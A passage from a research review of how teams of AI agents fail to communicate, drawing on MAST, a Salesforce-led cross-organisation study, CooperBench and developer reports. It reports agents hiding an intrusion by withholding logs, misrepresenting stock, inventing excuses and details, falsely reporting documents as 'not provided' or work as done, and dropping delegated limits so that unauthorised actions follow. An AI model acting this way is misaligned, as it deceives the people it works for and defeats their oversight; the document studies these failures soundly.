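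MAST's reported kappa of 0.77 is respectable, but it is a single figure for all 14 types. It is weak evidence of agreement on a type as rare as withheld information, because a validation sample will contain very few cases. In *Ask Your Advisor*, people agreed with the automatic judge on the main label in 35 of 40 runs, though the rate varied from 10 out of 10 for two of the systems to 7 out of 10 for another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents that serve different principals, also relies on automated labelling and acknowledges that it may have missed failures. Counts of the issues that developers file on open-source projects don't depend on reading traces, but they have other biases.

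### Do agents fail to model what others need to know?

Cemri and colleagues argue that the inter-agent failures occur because agents lack a working "theory of mind", the ability to represent what someone else knows and needs. They add that standard message formats, such as A2A or the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools, will not be enough, because the failures occurred even when agents within one framework wrote to each other in natural language. They think the remedy probably requires better message content, or models that are better at inferring what other agents need to be told.

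The phone agent's behaviour fits this explanation, since it had information the supervisor needed and gave no sign of recognising the need. But the agent could also have just been following an instruction to use the email address. The trace alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Ishfaq and Melo searched the MAST data for inter-agent failures that met four conditions: one agent had an identifiable role, belief or piece of knowledge; another agent acted without taking it into account; the trace showed what a better action would have been; and the case could be turned into a clear question with a clear answer. Of 242 runs with inter-agent labels, 39 (16%) met all four. In one of these, a Spotify agent needed an access token, but the supervisor acted as though an account password would work.

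They had already set aside another 258 runs from the AG2 framework. In these, one agent solved maths problems and its partner was a program that only executed code, so the solver had no partner's knowledge to misjudge. If these runs are included, an agent clearly failed to account for its partner's knowledge in 39 of 500 runs, about 8%.

This figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate. The conditions were strict because the aim was to write test questions, so a real failure of this kind could be excluded for lack of evidence in the trace. All 13 ChatDev runs the researchers examined were ambiguous, often because a setting that called for a graphical interface could have caused the failure instead. Results also varied greatly by model. In MetaGPT, 28 of 53 runs with GPT-4o qualified, compared with 4 of 47 with Claude. Theory of mind is thus a plausible explanation for some inter-agent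 failures, but the inter-agent label alone is poor evidence for it. The two types that fit the explanation most directly, withheld information and ignored input, are among the rarest in MAST's figures.

Failures among agents that share a framework and a language support part of the claim about protocols, since they show that being able to exchange messages is not enough. They don't show how a more demanding protocol would perform, because the runs did not test one. If a protocol had made the phone agent report, after a failed login, which user name the documentation required, the supervisor would have received the missing fact whether or not the phone agent understood that it was needed. But such a rule works only for needs that a designer foresees, and an agent can still report the wrong information, so there is still an argument for better models, though a weaker one.

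### What changes to ChatDev achieved

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair one of the systems, ChatDev. With GPT-4o, it completed 25.0% of 32 small programming projects. They had seen junior agents end conversations before the requirements were settled, so they first rewrote the role descriptions to let only the senior agent in a conversation end it. The success rate rose to 34.4%. In a second change, they turned the one-way sequence of steps into a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program had satisfied all the reviews, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds. This version completed 40.6% of the projects.

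ChatDev went from 8 of 32 projects to 11 with the first change and 13 with the second. If the second change had no effect, a difference of five or more projects would still occur about one time in five, and the first change's gain of three is even weaker evidence. On HumanEval, a larger set of short programming exercises, the same changes raised the score only from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%, respectively.

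The model stayed the same, so the improvement supports the view that some failures come from the design of the system. Even the better version failed on 19 of the 32 projects, which is why the researchers call for more thorough solutions. The two changes concerned who may end a discussion and how often the team checks its work. Neither required agents to state more in their messages or to confirm what they had understood, so the results don't show how many of the original 24 failures began with a message that another agent misread.

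## Failures between agents that work for different owners

In the systems behind MAST, all the agents serve one user and have no reason to mislead each other, as with ChatDev's programmer and tester. A seller's agent, however, may have good reason to mislead a buyer's agent, and neither can see the files and instructions the other works from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a Salesforce-led study from October 2026, examines how teams fail under these conditions, using more than 2,500 recorded runs of 488 scenarios.

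Each agent in the study was one of three commercial products (Claude Code, Codex or Cursor) running a 2026 model such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol or Grok 4.6. It ran in an isolated container with its own documents, tools and credentials, and received a private brief naming its principal (the person or organisation it acted for). The agents shared no files, but they could look each other up in a directory, send messages and wait for replies. In 374 of the scenarios, the principals wanted the same thing. Most of these were legal tasks, in which a lead agent and its specialists each held part of the case file. The other scenarios ranged from software releases and security incidents, where interests partly diverged, to auctions and contract negotiations.

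The researchers built the A²-Failures taxonomy from the traces. Its 20 failure types fall into four groups: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping a shared picture of the facts, verifying claims, and conduct towards the principal. Seven of the types have no counterpart in MAST.

### Why a single score hides these failures

The study scores runs at three levels. The first, the environment level, covers what the agents did, such as which tools they called and files they changed. The second covers the deliverable, which is scored, for example, against a rubric or the final state of a database. The third covers each agent's conduct in its messages, including whether it leaked secrets, made false claims or neglected its principal's interests.

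In one scenario, a vendor and a client had to agree on compensation for service outages. Their agents filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the deliverable. But the vendor's agent had revealed a confidential finding about the cause of one incident to justify refusing credit for it, and this showed up only in the conduct-level evaluation.

Failures to communicate can be just as hard to notice. In another run, a lead agent writing a zoning report said that nobody had supplied the text of the local ordinance. The only other agent had excerpts from it, but the lead had never messaged that agent. The report still scored 0.91 out of 1. Rubrics like this one measure what the deliverable covers, and a lead can cover a lot from its own files. Replacing the lead with a different product changed the scores considerably, while replacing the specialists produced about as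 many gains as losses.

The high score also raises doubt about the researchers' claim that no agent can complete the tasks alone, because this lead came close by the study's own measure. Either the rubric gave the missing text too little weight or the text mattered less than the researchers assumed.

### Asking nobody, or asking about the wrong document

Whether a lead contacted its specialists depended mostly on the wording of the task. In the legal scenarios, the researchers varied whether the assignment named the documents that the specialists held. Leads tended to write to the specialists when the documents were named and often wrote to nobody when they were not, although the directory was available in both cases. One lead, preparing a notice about preserving evidence for a lawsuit, decided that the four specialists on its list had "no role in this deliverable" and contacted none of them.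 Codex leads sent no messages in 46 runs, and they did not mention the other agents in any of those runs.

In one of the exceptions, another Codex lead noticed that its assignment referred to eight attached documents when it had only four, and it asked a colleague about the rest. An agent can apparently notice that information is missing without a hint about who has it, as long as something in its own files shows that it is missing.

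Some leads did write to specialists, but about material that only the leads had. In a task on leniency rules in competition law, the lead briefed a specialist on a privileged memo from its own files. The specialist replied that it had one investigation report but not the memo, which cleared up the misunderstanding. Other specialists answered such requests without mentioning that they lacked the document, and based their answers on the assumptions in the request. The lead then got its own assumptions back as a specialist's analysis, with no sign that the specialist had added nothing.

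### Acting before the answer arrives

A request can reach the right agent and still fail if the sender doesn't wait for the reply. In a task comparing estimates of market share, the lead wrote to two specialists and filed its memo after hearing back from only one. The other specialist, which had the expert report central to the task, was waiting for information from a colleague. By the time it tried to send its assessment, the lead was no longer receiving messages. The memo scored 0.95. Leads filed early more often as teams grew, because a lead with more specialists has more requests open at once.

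*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured a similar problem among personal assistants arranging a shared meal or trip for up to 16 people. In each scenario, one person had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Depending on the model, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed runs, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47–67%, because messages could arrive while the agent was busy. The order matched the request 56–68% of the time when the agent had it in context, and 19–36% when it did not.

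This difference alone doesn't prove that unread messages caused the failures. Reruns of failed episodes provide better evidence. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Claude Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns, compared with 45.5% without the block.

Even so, at least three in ten orders went against a request that the ordering agent had in its context. A clinic scenario in the same study separates the two problems more clearly. Urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and in some scenarios the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls, each of which could reach a different agent. In those scenarios, when Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time, the agent handling the booking had every relevant fact in 57% of cases. When teams of the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 failed, no agent ever had all the facts in about half of the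 cases. Better messages would therefore have helped Sonnet's patients more than Opus's.

### Documents "not provided"

Leads that contacted nobody often reported missing material as though it did not exist. In one run of the market-share task, the lead's memo listed the expert report and a sales spreadsheet as not reviewed "because not provided", although two specialists had them and the lead had written to neither. In a customer-records task, the coordinating agent left a case pending because the marketing agent and others had not issued a record, but none of the coordinating agent's four messages had gone to the marketing agent.

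These statements do more damage than saying nothing, because the reader assumes that someone looked. A lawyer who reads "not provided" may ask the client for a report that is already in the firm's files, or advise without it.

### Lost limits and records that disagree

An agent that delegates part of its job should pass on the limits its principal set, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* reports that agents dropped, narrowed or widened such limits when delegating tasks, which led to unauthorised actions. The paper gives no transcript of this type of failure, but it describes a similar case under a related type. A coordinating agent asked a legal specialist about a discount and received an approval with conditions, including a 7% cap on renewal and a 12-month limit on price protection. The coordinating agent never forwarded the approval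 to the agent responsible for the customer record, and the final record failed the check for those limits.

Agents for two parties often have to file records that agree, but the message protocol doesn't enforce agreement. In one security scenario, an incident commander's agent was covering up an intrusion. It withheld the log entry that would have settled what had happened and filed the incident as a fault in a content delivery network, while the forensics agent filed it as misuse of an access token. Both records passed validation because the software checked each one separately. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of shared records for agents of different organisations, describes a related problem in which two separate logs may each contain an event without giving either party the evidence to verify how the events connect.

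In another incident, an analyst's report contradicted itself. The analyst's agent had told the lead that the lead had isolated the wrong machine, but the lead refused to change course. The analyst's report then named the right machine in its text and the wrong one in the field for the contained host. The study counts this as an error, but the entry is defensible because the lead had said that it isolated that machine, and "contained host" could mean either the machine someone isolated or the one they should have isolated.

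Agents avoided such conflicts when they compared records before filing. In a negotiation over cloud services, the buyer's agent listed the dates, monthly commitment and discount exactly as it would file them and asked the seller's agent to report any difference before they filed, and their records matched. Changing the transport from the A2A message standard to a direct relay had no systematic effect on outcomes.

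### Nobody went back to the source

No agent in the traces went back to a source to check a factual claim made by another agent. The researchers conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless a procedure forces a check. Agents did carry out the checks that a procedure required. For example, a release agent that had to compare two versions of a model numerically, rejected the first submission and approved a later one after the differences disappeared.

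One task required the result of the 2026 World Cup final, which was played after the models were trained. The only agent with web access tried its built-in browsing tool twice, was refused, and told the others that it could not look anything up. It never tried a command-line request, which worked for a different agent in the same position. Its report was sincere but false, nobody questioned it, and its team failed as a result.

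The finding is only that agents did not seek new evidence about a peer's claim. They did compare claims with their own records, as the analyst did with the isolated machine, and sometimes objected. In many runs the receiver had no source to revisit, because the containers kept each agent's documents from the others by design, and the study does not count the runs in which the receiver had one.

Senders are not much more careful. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in year-long simulations. In 755 emails, the sender made at least one claim that it could have checked with a tool. The sender checked any such claim immediately before sending only 20.5% of these emails. Checking didn't clearly make claims more accurate. Of the claims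 that followed a relevant check, 44.1% were false, compared with 29.1% of the rest, although this gap could be due to chance or to agents checking mainly in complicated situations. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted a ledger that the sender could open, and in 73% of cases the sender had opened it within the previous simulated day.

### Misunderstanding and misrepresentation

A shopper's agent in the Salesforce-led study tried to buy eight tents. The warehouse held 40, but the merchant's agent replied that two were left on display and the rest depended on a factory delivery. The shopper's agent noticed that a public shipping board contradicted this and asked for the stock figures. The merchant's agent declined to give them and repeated its claim, and the shopper's agent gave up.

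The shopper's agent correctly understood the merchant's agent to be claiming that eight tents were unavailable. The failure was misrepresentation, in which the receiver understands the intended meaning but that meaning is false or misleading. Clarifying questions repair a misunderstanding because both parties want the receiver to end up with an accurate picture. A sender that is misrepresenting something will mostly repeat the claim when questioned, so the receiver needs evidence that the sender does not control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal with other organisations, suggests certificates that let an agent prove, for example, that it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance.

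An agent can also make a false statement that it believes, such as saying it has no web access when it does. An outside observer cannot distinguish this from a lie by the message alone. "Not provided" might come from an agent that never asked for a document, or from one ordered to conceal it. The Salesforce-led team compared claims with environment logs because the logs can show whether the agent had the document or contacted whoever did.

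Logs do not always reveal intent. Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the agents' emails as misaligned because they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. About 65% of those were false claims. A judge model read summaries of the senders' reasoning, which were available for 131 of the false-claim emails, and found explicit intent to mislead in none of them. Two other judge models found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. These results are consistent with most of the false claims being mistakes, but a summary can omit an intention, and the first judge also found knowing misrepresentation behind 69 emails that had looked harmless. When an agent falsely said that it had handed over goods, the researchers could not distinguish poor record-keeping from misrepresentation, even with the simulator's full logs. Only one author checked the classifier by hand, labelling 50 emails, and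 it caught 57% of those that the author considered misaligned.

When agents have different owners, withholding information is sometimes part of an agent's job, as when a negotiator conceals its lowest acceptable price. A compliance agent that conceals a breach is failing at its job. Even legitimate secrecy can make messages worse. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents a joint task and facts that each had to keep private. In about 35% of sampled cases, agents wrote so abstractly that their partners could not act on the messages, and they answered requests for clarification with more abstraction. Agents also invented details instead of saying that they could not disclose the real ones, which accounted for 41% of sampled task failures. When GPT-5.1 started the exchange, the completion rate fell from 81.8% without secrets to 71.3% with them, but it rose slightly for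 two open-weight models.

Agents can also lose track of whom they represent. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) found that agents sometimes abandoned their assigned role and mirrored the other party, at rates of up to 70% depending on the model and the setting.

### How common the failures are

The Salesforce-led study cannot show how often these failures occur in commerce today, and its researchers say they claim only to identify which failures occur. They built the scenarios to diagnose problems, so they deliberately gave important facts to another agent and told some agents to deceive. People verified the most consequential automated tags, but the paper reports no agreement score like MAST's kappa. Each product also ran models suited to it, so the results cannot separate the model's effect from that of the software around it.

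Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides a rare and more encouraging record of agents trading real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained in plain English with no preset negotiation protocol. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees exchanged the goods as agreed and, on average, rated the deals as fair. However, the experiment did not measure misunderstandings, all the agents ran on Claude, and the traders were colleagues with $100 each and little reason to deceive one another.

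Some of its oddities would be hard to detect from the messages alone. While arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a late reply and invented a recent house move as the excuse. Another bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, and the agents could not consult their owners once trading began.

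## What developers of deployed systems report

Companies that run teams of agents have published accounts of what went wrong, which are best read as case reports. One case is enough to show that a failure happens in real use, and the builders can say what they changed afterwards. But most accounts give no rates, and builders choose which failures to publish. They also tend to change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a small business's report on five months of work with agents, draws on about 4,000 recorded conversations but warns that its counts come from one team and have selection effects.

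### Instructions that allow several readings

GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, uses agents to sort issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and requests) and to propose code changes. In a February 2026 GitHub blog post, Gwen Davis, a content strategist at the company, blames most failures of multi-agent systems on missing structure rather than weak models. For example, an agent might close an issue that another agent has just opened, or ship a change that fails a later check it did not know about.

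Davis gives "Analyze this issue and help the team take action" as an example of a poor instruction. One agent might close the issue, another might assign it to someone and a third might do nothing, all with good reason. She recommends a schema, a fixed list of named fields that software can check. The agent must return exactly one of four actions: ask for specified missing information, assign the issue to a named person, close it as a duplicate of a numbered issue, or do nothing. If it returns anything else, the system retries or escalates.

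Such a schema catches malformed replies, including the changing field names and data types that Davis says often break these systems early on. The agent still has to work out which of the four actions the sender wanted. If it wrongly decides that two similar reports describe the same bug, it can enter "close as duplicate" with a valid issue number, and the reply will pass the check. Davis gives no failure counts from before or after the change, and the post also promotes GitHub's products, so the only support for her claim about model capability is the company's own statement.

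In early 2026, agents run by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, spent about a week building a web browser, at a peak of roughly 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this scale amplified every unclear instruction. When told to implement the browser specifications, agents went deep into obscure features. The developers had thought it obvious that the browser should be reasonably fast, but the agents gave speed enough weight only after the developers added explicit instructions and enforced time limits. When told to "generate many tasks", agents tended to produce only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 made them much more ambitious. People wrote the original instructions, but planner agents turned them into tasks for hundreds of worker agents, so one loose phrase could affect a great deal of code.

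Lin attributes the browser's weaknesses to its specification and says the system followed its instructions exactly. One of his examples fits this poorly. The agents were told to build the browser from scratch, but they used existing libraries for parts they could have written themselves. Lin calls this an oversight in the instructions and says a later run, which listed the forbidden libraries, corrected it. But "from scratch" is fairly clear English, and another observer could say the agents disregarded a requirement. The later run doesn't show which explanation is right, because an explicit ban could help an agent that had misunderstood as well as one that had taken a shortcut.

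### Fewer handoffs and fuller reports

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in customers' cloud systems. *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent* (2025), by a Microsoft employee who posts as sanchitmehta, describes a version with more than 50 specialist agents, each responsible for one cloud service. When an investigation crossed into another service, the agent in charge handed over control along with the running context and intermediate results. Even with this information, the system almost always failed on problems that needed more than four handoffs.

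Many of the problems concerned which agent should do the work. The orchestrator sometimes told users that it couldn't help because it had no information about a suitable specialist three handoffs away. Some agents passed tasks back and forth, each leaving the work to the other. Specialists also investigated symptoms in their own service when the root cause was in another. The content of messages caused problems too, since a specialist with poorly written instructions could return confused results that misled the orchestrator.

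The limit of four handoffs is hard to interpret, because a problem that spans five services would probably be harder for a single agent too. The team replaced the specialists with a few generalists and moved the specialist knowledge into files that agents could open when needed. sanchitmehta reports that reliability improved but gives no success rates. The generalists also relied on broad command-line tools that the team had introduced earlier, so fewer handoffs may not be the only reason for the improvement.

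Removing subagents also removes the isolation that keeps the orchestrator's context clear. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, considers this isolation the main value of subagents and advises giving the orchestrator explicit rules for when and how to delegate. He describes the work as exploratory and based on a single incident.

Some handoffs are unavoidable because the agents belong to different companies. For these cases, *Shared Agent Context* (dbandaru, 2026) describes a design in which Microsoft's agent and a partner's agent talk directly while they work on an incident. They also keep a shared record in a system the customer already uses, such as GitHub Issues, so the context remains available afterward.

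Cursor tried close coordination first and then largely abandoned it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how agents of equal rank used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. A lock allowed only one agent at a time to edit the file, but agents held it too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and none took responsibility for the whole project.

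In the final design, workers don't communicate with each other. Each receives a task from a planner and returns one report on the work it did, its findings, its concerns and any departures from the plan.

Lin says this design has needed no major changes since. In his earlier post, he described a version in which a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. He wrote that this version solved most of the coordination problems but was still far from optimal. Cursor later removed the judge to keep the system simple. Cursor's developers were still experimenting, so their statements about what worked are provisional.

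### Issues filed on open-source projects

Developers who use open-source agent software often report problems on the projects' GitHub pages. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Rehman, Kashif and colleagues collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They used a language model to pick out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and a manual check reduced these to 944. The first author sorted these into 17 categories, and colleagues reviewed the results.

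Only 25 of the issues (2.6%) fell into the communication category. Twelve involved badly formatted messages and six involved connection failures. In one issue, a developer reported that the agent receiving users' requests occasionally sent "incorrect or malformed information" to the other agents. In another, a network or proxy fault prevented agents from reaching each other over A2A. In a third, a subagent ran a tool successfully, but notice of its success never reached the user interface.

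The category is narrow, and the study counts several related problems elsewhere:

| Type of issue | Category in the study | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| All communication issues | Communication | 25 |
| Failed coordination or handoff | Orchestration and execution | 62 |
| Shared context lost between agents | Memory and state | 42 |
| Agents see different versions of shared data | Memory and state | 36 |

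Together these make up 165 issues, or 17.5% of the sample. This share is closer to that of inter-agent failures in MAST, but many of the 165 issues concern software that failed to deliver or store information. In those cases, the agents may have correctly understood everything they received.

The categories also overlap. In one CrewAI issue, a manager agent delegated work using structured data where the software expected plain text. The paper presents this as an orchestration issue in one place and a tool issue in another, and it would fit the communication category equally well.

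The language model that filtered the issues probably missed some relevant ones. In a trial on 500 randomly chosen issues, two people found 102 that concerned multi-agent systems. The model flagged 110, and its labels differed from theirs on 48 issues, so it missed 20 of the 102. It tended to miss issues whose relevance was clear only from context, which could easily include complaints about misread messages. At the rate people found in the trial, the full collection would contain about 4,700 relevant issues, nearly five times the final 944. Either the researchers applied stricter criteria in the full study, or the filter missed a far larger share of relevant issues than it did in the trial.

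### Why a misread message rarely becomes a bug report

An issue enters this sample only if someone notices a failure, blames the software for it and reports it, and the project then closes the report. A malformed message often meets these conditions, because it tends to stop the run with an error, but a misread message seldom meets them. In the software-release example, the developer sees "Done, old test accounts removed" and has nothing to report. If the payment partner complains at the end of the year, the developer will probably rewrite the planner's instructions, since nothing in the open-source software is broken. Annotators who read traces can find such failures even when no user has complained, which is probably the main reason their figures are so much higher.

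Intermittent failures are also hard to report usefully. Of 128 issues that Rehman and colleagues describe as unsolved, 27 involved problems that were hard to reproduce. One agent occasionally failed to transfer a task to a team member, and it took substantial investigation to find that the agents were sharing a single model instance. A misreading that happens in one run out of twenty would be at least as hard to track down. The study left out open issues, where problems that nobody can reproduce are likely to accumulate.

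*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) covers bug reports from four agent projects, including CrewAI and OpenAI's Codex. It keeps only reports in which the fault depends on a specific response from the model. This should exclude most network and installation faults, so the sample may come closer to capturing misreadings, but it still includes only problems that users noticed and reported.

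In at least one example from Rehman and colleagues' study, agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit misinterpreted each other's messages because the software had labelled agents' responses as user input. A model normally treats the user's text as a request, so an agent could take another agent's passing remark as an instruction. Some model interfaces make such mislabelling more likely because they were designed for one user and one assistant. In another issue, Anthropic's interface rejected a series of agents' messages because it required the two roles to alternate. Software that connects a team of agents to such an interface has to present some of them as the user, and the receiving agent may not know who sent a message unless the text names the sender.

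Other issues looked like inattentive agents but were caused by the software around them. Agents in a framework called PraisonAI kept using the web address example.com, although the user had specified another one, because the software had not passed the context on to the agents' tools, which fell back on a built-in default. Someone reading only the trace could reasonably conclude that the agents had ignored an instruction. In another PraisonAI issue, an agent received a handoff with no task in it, because the software added the user's message to the history only after the model had processed the handoff. For failures like these, issue reports can be better evidence than traces, because people who knew the code looked for the cause. They did not always find it, and the study could identify a cause for only 57% of the issues.

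## Experiments in which agents must talk to finish a task

In an experiment, software can grade the result and detect a failure even when both agents believe they succeeded, whereas a bug report depends on someone noticing the problem. Researchers can also give the whole task to one agent and measure how much the success rate drops when two agents have to share it.

### How CooperBench works

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library, and each must add a different feature. Each agent sees the description of its own feature but not the other's. The features are small, at 52 changed lines on average, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for each pool of features to prove that they can coexist. They chose features that touch the same code, and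 in 77% of tasks their reference solutions for the two features conflict.

The agents work at the same time on separate copies of the code, and neither can open the other's files. They can send each other free-form messages at any time, and each message appears in the receiver's context at its next step. Each agent can take up to 100 actions. Software then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features on the merged code. If the agents changed the same lines in different ways, the ordinary merge stops with a conflict. The software next tries keeping both versions, then uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. A task passes only if both features work.

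The table shows the share of tasks passed in January 2026 by a single agent that built both features, by pairs of agents that could not message each other, and by pairs that could.

| Model | One agent | Pair, no messages | Pair with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
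| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

Khatua and colleagues report in summary that pairs of agents using the two leading models passed 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent. Their detailed counts show a slightly smaller drop, with GPT-5 pairs passing 58% as many tasks as a single GPT-5 agent and Claude pairs 55% as many as a single Claude agent. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

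Splitting work always makes it somewhat harder, so a drop in performance alone doesn't prove that the agents coordinated badly. The version of the paper presented in October 2026 adds two comparisons. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks, while agents solved three in ten. And when Khatua and colleagues looked only at tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of agents using the best models still failed about half the time.

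### What the messages achieved

Letting agents message each other made no significant difference to success for any of the five models, although agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. About a third of the messages were plans, a third questions and a third status updates.

The messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the scores, partly because of how the work was graded. When the software used only the ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without, and Claude pairs passed 16.7% and 12.3%. The later merging steps recovered more of the work from pairs without messages, and the advantage disappeared. With these two models, the same messages would have helped a company whose tools lacked those steps. With MiniMax-M2, messages didn't help even under the ordinary merge.

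When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The difference was significant in seven of eight bands of task difficulty. In runs without conflicts, agents also mentioned more line numbers and file names, and sent more plans per question. But agents weren't randomly assigned to plan early or to ask fewer questions, and an agent that is already in trouble has more reason to ask. The figures therefore aren't evidence against asking, which is in theory the better choice when a sender doesn't know what the receiver needs.

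### Agreeing where to edit and what to write

To avoid a merge conflict, the agents must agree on who edits which lines. To pass the tests, they must also agree on what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues call these spatial and semantic coordination, and found that agents were much better at spatial coordination.

One case comes from Jinja, a library for producing web pages and other text from templates. Two agents had to add options to a function that groups items, for example users by city. The first agent's option, `case_sensitive`, decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group. It had to be off by default, to match the library's sorting function. The second agent's option reverses the order of the groups. Both options go in the same short block of code, where separate edits would conflict even on different lines. The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words,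 mostly about line ranges and insertion points. To avoid a conflict, the second agent decided to include both options in its own version. It then reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. The first agent didn't object, and the task failed.

In the paper's account, the first agent stated the correct default value and the second agent's report contained the wrong one, but neither agent compared the two. The paper presents this as a failure to discuss the default, which doesn't quite fit, because both values were in the conversation.

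The instructions may partly explain why agents talked about little except line numbers. After watching earlier runs fail because messages were vague about location, the researchers told agents to prevent merge conflicts and to give exact file paths and line numbers. They didn't ask agents to agree on default values or behaviour.

### Messages received and not used

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

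| Cause | Share of 50 runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent clearly said what it was doing, and the other worked as if it were not |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised, or said it had done |
| Communication | 26% | Agents left questions unanswered or did not share what the other needed |

In about three-quarters of these runs, an agent stated the relevant information but one of the agents failed to act on it. The receiver was the one who failed to act in the largest group. In the commitment group, the sender didn't keep a promise that its partner had understood and relied on. For example, one agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and later marked it as complete, but the merged code didn't contain it. The partner couldn't find out because it couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code.

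In another run, one agent wrote a pattern for recognising identifiers in curly braces and warned its partner that adding the same pattern would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that pattern. The partner's version left out the braces, and the tests failed. Hao Zhu, a lead author, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) that he had expected agents with good English to coordinate more closely, but that their fluency often hid failures.

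None of the three causes is strictly misreading, though some expectation failures could have begun with a misreading. The shares are rough estimates. The researchers assigned the causes by hand because identifying them requires interpretation, and with only 50 runs, the true share of expectation failures could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may partly cause these failures. Developers train models to distrust statements they can't check, which makes sense when users may mislead them, but an agent whose partner works in a separate copy has to take some claims on trust. This hypothesis fits the expectation failures better than the commitment failures, where partners trusted too much.

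### Where the gap stands with later models

The January scores are out of date. CooperBench (2026), the project's own report site, published a run of the whole benchmark with GPT-5.5 in May, and CooperBench (2026) added a comparison on 50 pairs of features a few days later. Both used OpenAI's Codex as the agent software for these results:

| Arrangement | Whole benchmark | 50-pair sample |
|---|---|---|
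| Pair without shared code | not run | 27% |
| Pair with shared code | 51% | 56% |
| One agent | 56% | 51% |
| Lead and member | 61% | 62% |

A pair that could not share code used a newer model than January's GPT-5 pairs but did no better. The sample is small and the agent software differs from January's, but the gap between the pair and a single agent was still nearly half. The gap was similar with Claude Opus 4.6. On 47 tasks cited in *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single agent passed 26 and an ordinary pair passed 13.

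Most of the gap closed when both agents could fetch each other's work with git, the standard tool for sharing and merging code. A pair with git scored five points below a single agent on the whole benchmark and five points above on the sample, where chance alone could shift the score by about that much. But sharing code led the two agents in 32% of pairs to copy each other so thoroughly that they submitted identical code, often with one of the features missing.

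In the arrangement that beat a single agent, one of the two agents was the lead. The pair kept a task list and a shared notepad, and the lead combined both features and tested the result. After the other agent finished, the lead typically worked alone for about two more minutes, roughly as long as the other agent had worked in total. Part of the gain may therefore come from having one agent that sees everything, which makes the pair less dependent on messages. Without the shared notepad, success on the sample fell from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46. Removing a set of formal commands for sending and answering requests had no clear effect.

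The software around the model also affects the score. With mini-swe-agent, a simpler open-source agent, GPT-5.5 scored 56% alone, 42% as a pair with git and 58% with a lead. The CooperBench analysis of one lead-and-member run found 22 failures in which the two agents' changes merged without conflict but didn't work together, for example because both agents had written the same helper function differently. Even with a 2026 model, agents were still agreeing on where to edit without settling what to write there.

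In June, CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) had agents work one after the other. On 14 closely linked pairs of features, a single agent and agents working in turn each passed 5, while agents working in parallel on a divided task passed 2. Agents working in turn passed 8 when the first left behind a test that the second had to keep passing. The sample is small, and the test didn't help on a set where the second agent had not been breaking the first one's feature. But such a test has an advantage over a message, because the second agent can't acknowledge it and then ignore it without the failure showing.

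Du and colleagues also report a 79.1% success rate for their own system, in which agents turn lessons from past conflicts into rules that software enforces. That figure isn't comparable with the 61% above, because they excluded 183 task pairs as broken, more than a quarter of the benchmark. Older absolute scores are probably too low because they include those broken pairs. Comparisons between one agent and two on the same tasks are less affected. On the 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, their system passed 28 and a single agent passed 26, a difference too small to mean much.

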